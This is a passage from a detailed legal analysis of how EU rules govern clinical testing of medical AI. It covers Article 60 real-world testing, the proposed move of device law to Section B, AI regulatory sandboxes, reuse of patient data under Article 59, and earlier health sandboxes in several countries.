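The sponsor could also argue that the study ends before August 2028 and that the software is not yet classified as high-risk. Even if a study that breaks Article 60 counted as putting the software into service, the main high-risk duties would not apply before the study ended. But the sponsor could not then claim the grace period for older systems. Recital 39 of the amendment reserves it for types of system with at least one unit "lawfully" on the market or in service before the deadline, and a study version without a CE mark would probably not qualify.

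A cautious sponsor would add enough hospitals to enrol about 583 patients a month, so that enrolment finishes within a year, and would include the Article 61 information in the consent form. It would also ask both market surveillance authorities in writing whether they expect a separate plan. These steps are minor compared with losing the last two months of data.

### Medical AI that is not high-risk

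Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, and so does question 25 of the FAQ. Developers of ordinary class I software, non-sterile class A tests and most devices that hospitals make for their own use therefore cannot use Article 60, and the pre-market exclusion does not cover real-world testing of these products either. Taken literally, the definition of real-world testing would treat testing such a product outside a sandbox as putting it into service.

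This has little practical effect, because the AI Act imposes few duties on such products even once they are in service. Device law still governs any clinical study. By contrast, a hospital's own triage model can fall under Article 60 through Annex III.

### What would change if devices moved to Section B

In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I as part of a wider reform of device law. Medical AI would then no longer fall under Article 60 simply because it is a device. Under the new Article 60a, each Member State could choose whether to allow real-world testing of Section B products. Before allowing it, a Member State would need to adopt a framework for the testing and notify the Commission.

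These frameworks would keep many of the same conditions, including the 12-month limit, prior consent and deletion of data. They would not have to require the 30-day approval procedure, EU registration or reversible outputs. A company could test a self-adjusting insulin pump under Article 60a in one country and find no such framework in another.

For ordinary clinical studies, however, the move would probably settle the dispute in favour of device law. Article 2(2) of the AI Act lists the few articles that apply to Section B products, and Article 60 is not among them. Article 60a is only an option for testing whether a system meets the AI Act's requirements, so clinical investigations under the MDR would not depend on a state adopting a framework.

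MedTech Europe and DIGITALEUROPE, which represents digital technology companies, support the move. Supporters argue that device makers already need clinical evidence, risk management and usually a notified body, and that a second set of requirements adds cost and delay. The confusion over Article 60 is a good example. Speakers at a conference in Barcelona also called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*, but that could mean either clearer guidance or a move to Section B.

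The main argument against the move is that device law does not fully cover AI-specific risks. In recital 37 of the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council stated that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them". After a move, the AI Act's requirements would apply to devices only through device law, and patients could be less well protected until device law included them. To avoid such a gap when they moved machinery to Section B, lawmakers required the Commission to write the AI requirements into machinery law in time for August 2028.

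Article 60a is also poorly suited to testing that involves patients. It was drafted for products such as cars and trains, and directs authorities to remove obstacles to using physical public infrastructure. Its last paragraph provides that requirements in sector law shall not affect the article "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". A state could try to use this sentence to set aside the MDR's safeguards for devices, such as the rules on studies with children. Any move should explicitly rule this out.

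The device reform is not yet law. When EU health ministers met in September 2026, the association of Germany's TÜV testing and certification companies warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against using the reform to take medical products out of the AI Act. The association's members have a commercial interest in testing, but the warning shows that this change was still under discussion that autumn. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on it, sponsors have to plan their studies with Article 60 in mind.

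## What an AI regulatory sandbox offers a health project

The AI Act's other route for testing on patients is the AI regulatory sandbox, in which a public authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system for a limited time. Sandboxes are open to any AI system, so the maker of ordinary class I software, who cannot use Article 60, can use one to test it in a hospital.

Each Member State must have at least one national sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act first required. A state may share one with other states or join an existing one that gives it equivalent national coverage. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke also lets the Commission's AI Office open an EU-level sandbox for systems that the Office supervises itself, mainly those built on general-purpose models. The X-ray reader would therefore normally go to a national sandbox.

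### From application to exit report

Articles 57 and 58 set out the main stages and leave the details to an implementing regulation. In December 2025, the European Commission asked for comments on a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025). It was still working on the rules in late May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), and does not appear to have adopted them by early December. Anything based on the draft could still change.

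| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The provider applies, alone or with a hospital | None |
| Decision | The authority accepts or rejects the project | 3 months |
| Sandbox plan | Both sides agree on aims, methods, safeguards and an end date | "Without undue delay" (draft) |
| Participation | The provider develops or tests the system under supervision | Depends on the project; the authority may extend it |
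| Exit report | The authority describes the activities, results and lessons | 2 months after participation ends (draft) |

Under the draft, the authority would consider whether the project faces a specific regulatory difficulty, how much others could learn from it, its public benefit, its maturity and economic viability, and how innovative it is. An ordinary AI tool for reading X-rays might rate poorly on innovation. It would have a stronger case if the manufacturer wanted to work out how to retrain the model during a study. Small companies would have priority and take part free, apart from exceptional costs, while larger ones might pay a fee.

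If the project involves testing in real-world conditions, the sandbox plan must now include the real-world testing plan. During the test, the authority gives guidance and can ask for more information. If it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, it can suspend the testing or end the company's participation.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, warned in its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (6 March 2026) that authorities may find it complex or even impossible to judge a project's economic viability. It also wanted them to consider, when selecting projects, which other authorities each project needs. This would help hospitals, because a device study might otherwise be accepted into a sandbox before anyone finds out that the device authority has no staff to spare for it.

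### More time for the study, and a report for the notified body

A sandbox could exempt the X-ray study from the 12-month limit. Under Article 76(2), the authority checks sandbox tests against Article 60 but may waive its conditions on the time limit and on protecting vulnerable participants. The study could then run for its full 14 months even if Article 60 applies to clinical investigations. The authority cannot waive prior consent or reversible outputs under Article 76(2), so a sandbox would not solve the problem for the cardiac arrest software or the insulin pump that sets its own doses.

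However, the manufacturer may not be able to start in a sandbox in April 2027, because it would have to apply by early January and its Member State may not have a sandbox before August. The manufacturer could instead start the study under the MDR and apply as soon as a sandbox opens. It would then have a decision by early November 2027, well before the 12 months run out in April 2028. Neither the AI Act nor the draft explains whether a sandbox can take over a test that has already begun, so the manufacturer should ask the authority before relying on this.

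After leaving the sandbox, the manufacturer receives an exit report and, if it asks, written proof of the activities it completed. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take both documents "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". If participation ended with the study in June 2028, the report would be due by the end of August, when the manufacturer would be preparing for certification.

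The exit report is evidence of compliance with the AI Act. It might persuade the notified body to spend less time on the software's logs or the checks for biased data, but it cannot replace the clinical evaluation that the MDR requires. If the X-ray reader misses too many collapsed lungs, a good exit report will not get it certified. Under the draft, leaving a sandbox gives no presumption of conformity and is not approval to market the product, so the company still needs its CE mark.

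Taking part also carries some risk. Under the draft, the exit report records any serious incidents, and market surveillance authorities could later ask the sandbox authority for more information on the product. The full report would be published only if the manufacturer agreed, but the sandbox authority could publish key non-confidential findings. A manufacturer should therefore mark its trade secrets in the sandbox plan, because under the draft, everything else is presumed open to disclosure.

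### Protection from fines depends on the device authority

Under Article 57(12), a participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaching the AI Act. This protection is of limited use to the X-ray manufacturer, because the main high-risk duties start only after the study ends. The manufacturer is more likely to breach the MDR. For example, the sandbox authority might consider a retrained model a minor change, and the manufacturer might then switch to it without notifying the Member States. The manufacturer would have followed the guidance but may still have broken device law.

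The protection from fines extends to other laws only where the authorities responsible for those laws "were actively involved" in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. Article 57(10) requires the sandbox authority to involve data protection authorities and any others whose remit covers the system, which should include the device authority. But a device authority could be associated with a sandbox without actively supervising a particular product. If it only received a copy of the plan and did not comment, the manufacturer could probably still be fined under the MDR.

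These authorities are often separate. *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes a pilot sandbox run by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, while BfArM decides on clinical investigations. The X-ray manufacturer should ask both BfArM and the device authority in the second Member State to agree in writing which MDR duties they will supervise, and to answer questions about those duties during the study. The implementing regulation must ensure that sandbox participation has the same legal effects across the EU, but it's doubtful that one country's device authority can give up another's power to impose fines.

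The protection has other gaps:

- It covers only administrative fines, so an authority can still stop the study, and prosecutors can bring charges where national law makes a breach a crime.
- The participant remains liable for damage to third parties. If a patient suffers harm because the software missed a collapsed lung, the patient can claim compensation as if there were no sandbox.
- The sentence on AI Act fines mentions only "prospective providers". A company that tests a major update to software it already sells could find itself unprotected, although the draft would let it take part.

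### The study still needs MDR permission and ethics approval

Articles 57 and 58 do not replace the MDR's application procedure or ethics review. The AI Act leaves product safety law intact, and under the draft, sandbox testing should not affect other EU or national law on testing in real-world conditions. Participants also remain responsible for complying with any EU law not supervised in the sandbox. The X-ray sponsor must therefore still apply in both Member States and obtain a favourable ethics opinion where national law requires one.

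Article 57(11) tells authorities to use their discretion to support innovation, but only "within the limits of the relevant law". A device authority can answer questions early, coordinate its review with the sandbox authority or accept one description of the study for both procedures. It cannot let the sponsor skip an application that the MDR makes compulsory.

The draft foresees device studies in sandboxes. It says that testing of AI in regulated products could take place "with the involvement of the sectoral competent authority", as appropriate. A sandbox would be most useful for a device study if the device authority took part from the first meeting. Without that authority, the company gets advice on the AI Act from one body and must take its clinical questions to another.

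### Reusing patient records under Article 59

Hospitals hold large archives of scans that they collected for treatment. Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data like this to develop, train and test AI in the public interest, including for detecting and diagnosing disease. Recital 140 describes the article as a legal basis for this reuse, so a project that meets the conditions need not ask thousands of former patients for consent under the GDPR. The main conditions are:

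- the project needs the data to meet one or more of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and anonymised or synthetic data would not do the job;
- the data stay in a separate, protected environment under the prospective provider's control, and only authorised people have access;
- the participant monitors for high risks to the people concerned and can stop the processing;
- nobody shares personal data created in the sandbox outside it;
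- the processing does not lead to measures or decisions affecting the people whose data it uses;
- the participant deletes the data when participation or the retention period ends;
- the participant keeps logs and a full description of the training and testing, and the authority publishes a short summary of the project.

The X-ray manufacturer could use Article 59 to check whether its software misses more tumours in women or older patients. It would need each scan together with the patient's sex, age and later diagnosis, and anonymising the records might remove details needed for the comparison. But Article 59 does not override national laws that restrict the reuse of health data, so a hospital would still have to check its rules on medical confidentiality.

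Article 59 is unsuitable for live care because the processing it covers must not lead to decisions about patients. When a radiologist sees an alert and orders a CT scan, the processing has led to such a decision. The clinical investigation therefore needs another legal basis under the GDPR. A silent run is more likely to qualify, since no clinician sees the output.

But even a test on old records can lead to a decision about a patient. If the software finds a tumour that a radiologist missed last year, Article 59, read literally, forbids calling the patient back, because that would be a measure affecting the patient. It would be wrong to leave the patient uninformed for this reason. The manufacturer, the hospital, the ethics committee and the data protection authority should agree beforehand how to handle such findings and on what legal basis.

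A notified body may want to rerun the software on the original images after the sandbox has closed, but the images may already have been deleted. The article requires deletion when participation ends "or" when the retention period ends, and does not specify which date applies if they differ. The sandbox plan should also set this date.

Other sandbox projects cannot rely on Article 59. The EDPS asked the Commission to state explicitly that participants still need a valid legal basis under data protection law. It also recommended that every sandbox plan involving personal data list the categories of data and the safeguards.

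### What earlier health projects tested

The best-known European sandbox projects in health predate the AI Act's sandbox rules. In 2021, the French data protection authority, CNIL, opened a sandbox for digital health. One participant, Lille University Hospital, worked on federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patient records. CNIL advised on how to do this lawfully but could not suspend the GDPR for the project.

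Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, and its data protection authority has run a similar sandbox. In 2021 and 2022, the authority worked with Helse Bergen, a public hospital trust, on a tool to identify patients who were likely to be readmitted. They examined the legal basis for the tool and what patients should know about it. In 2022, the authority and Akershus University Hospital studied whether a program that estimates heart failure risk from ECG recordings might be less accurate for some groups. Differences by ethnicity were hard to check because Norwegian patient records do not include it.

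These projects dealt with questions that a clinical investigation might never cover, such as whether a hospital may lawfully use its records to predict readmissions. They did not provide the clinical evidence that a device needs for certification.

Spain came closer to the AI Act's model. Its sandbox is based on a 2023 national decree and opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament's research service. In December 2025 the Spanish AI authority published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on the sandbox's early experience. The guidelines are useful to other companies, but they give little indication of how much time a sandbox would save in certifying a medical device.

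The MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. Its pilot, which ended in April 2025, included Philips software that drafts part of a radiology report. Participants could ask the MHRA directly about the device law it enforces, but taking part did not give them approval to sell. An EU sandbox could offer similar access only if the device authority were closely involved.

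### Will the national sandboxes be ready?

Progress was slow before the deadline moved. Marcelin cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working sandbox, five Member States were setting one up and 16 had not announced any plans. In April 2026, the Parliament's research service raised three concerns:

- **Design.** An early prototype needs different support from a nearly finished product, so a sandbox with a single track will suit some participants badly.
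- **Fragmentation.** Some authorities will have more money and staff than others, and companies might choose the least strict sandbox.
- **Time.** Member States had to plan their sandboxes and train staff before the Commission had adopted common rules.

The 2026 amendment gave Member States another year, but the last problem will remain until there is an implementing regulation. The second problem may be worse in health than elsewhere, because a good medical sandbox needs people who understand AI, clinical studies and data protection. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, adds that sandboxes must also be attractive to providers. A company with a single product and a tight budget may reasonably decide that advice and an exit report are not worth three months of waiting and another plan to negotiate.

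### Device sandboxes and the Council recommendation

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform device law would also create a legal basis for regulatory sandboxes for medical devices. These could suit clinical questions better than an AI sandbox, because device law would govern them directly. Their usefulness would depend on whether the final text allows any departure from the normal study rules and on how it protects patients.

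Another proposed sandbox is of no use to device manufacturers because it excludes products likely to fall under the MDR or IVDR. Slides from the Council of the EU on the draft law, apparently the European Biotech Act, describe it as a sandbox for products that no other sandbox framework covers.

On 4 December 2026 the Council announced a recommendation with common principles for sandboxes in all sectors. The Council asks Member States to set clear conditions on eligibility, liability, intellectual property and how a product reaches the market after testing, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). It also encourages cross-border sandboxes in which the authorities agree how to share responsibility. Such a sandbox would suit the X-ray study, which involves at least two authorities in each of two countries.

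The recommendation changes little for medical AI, though. The Commission aimed its proposal at areas "not yet covered by EU legislation" (press release reproduced in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser*, 2026), and the AI Act already has its own sandbox rules. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the non-binding proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The Council noted that sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from legal requirements, but a Member State cannot use a recommendation to exempt a hospital study from the MDR, which is binding EU law.
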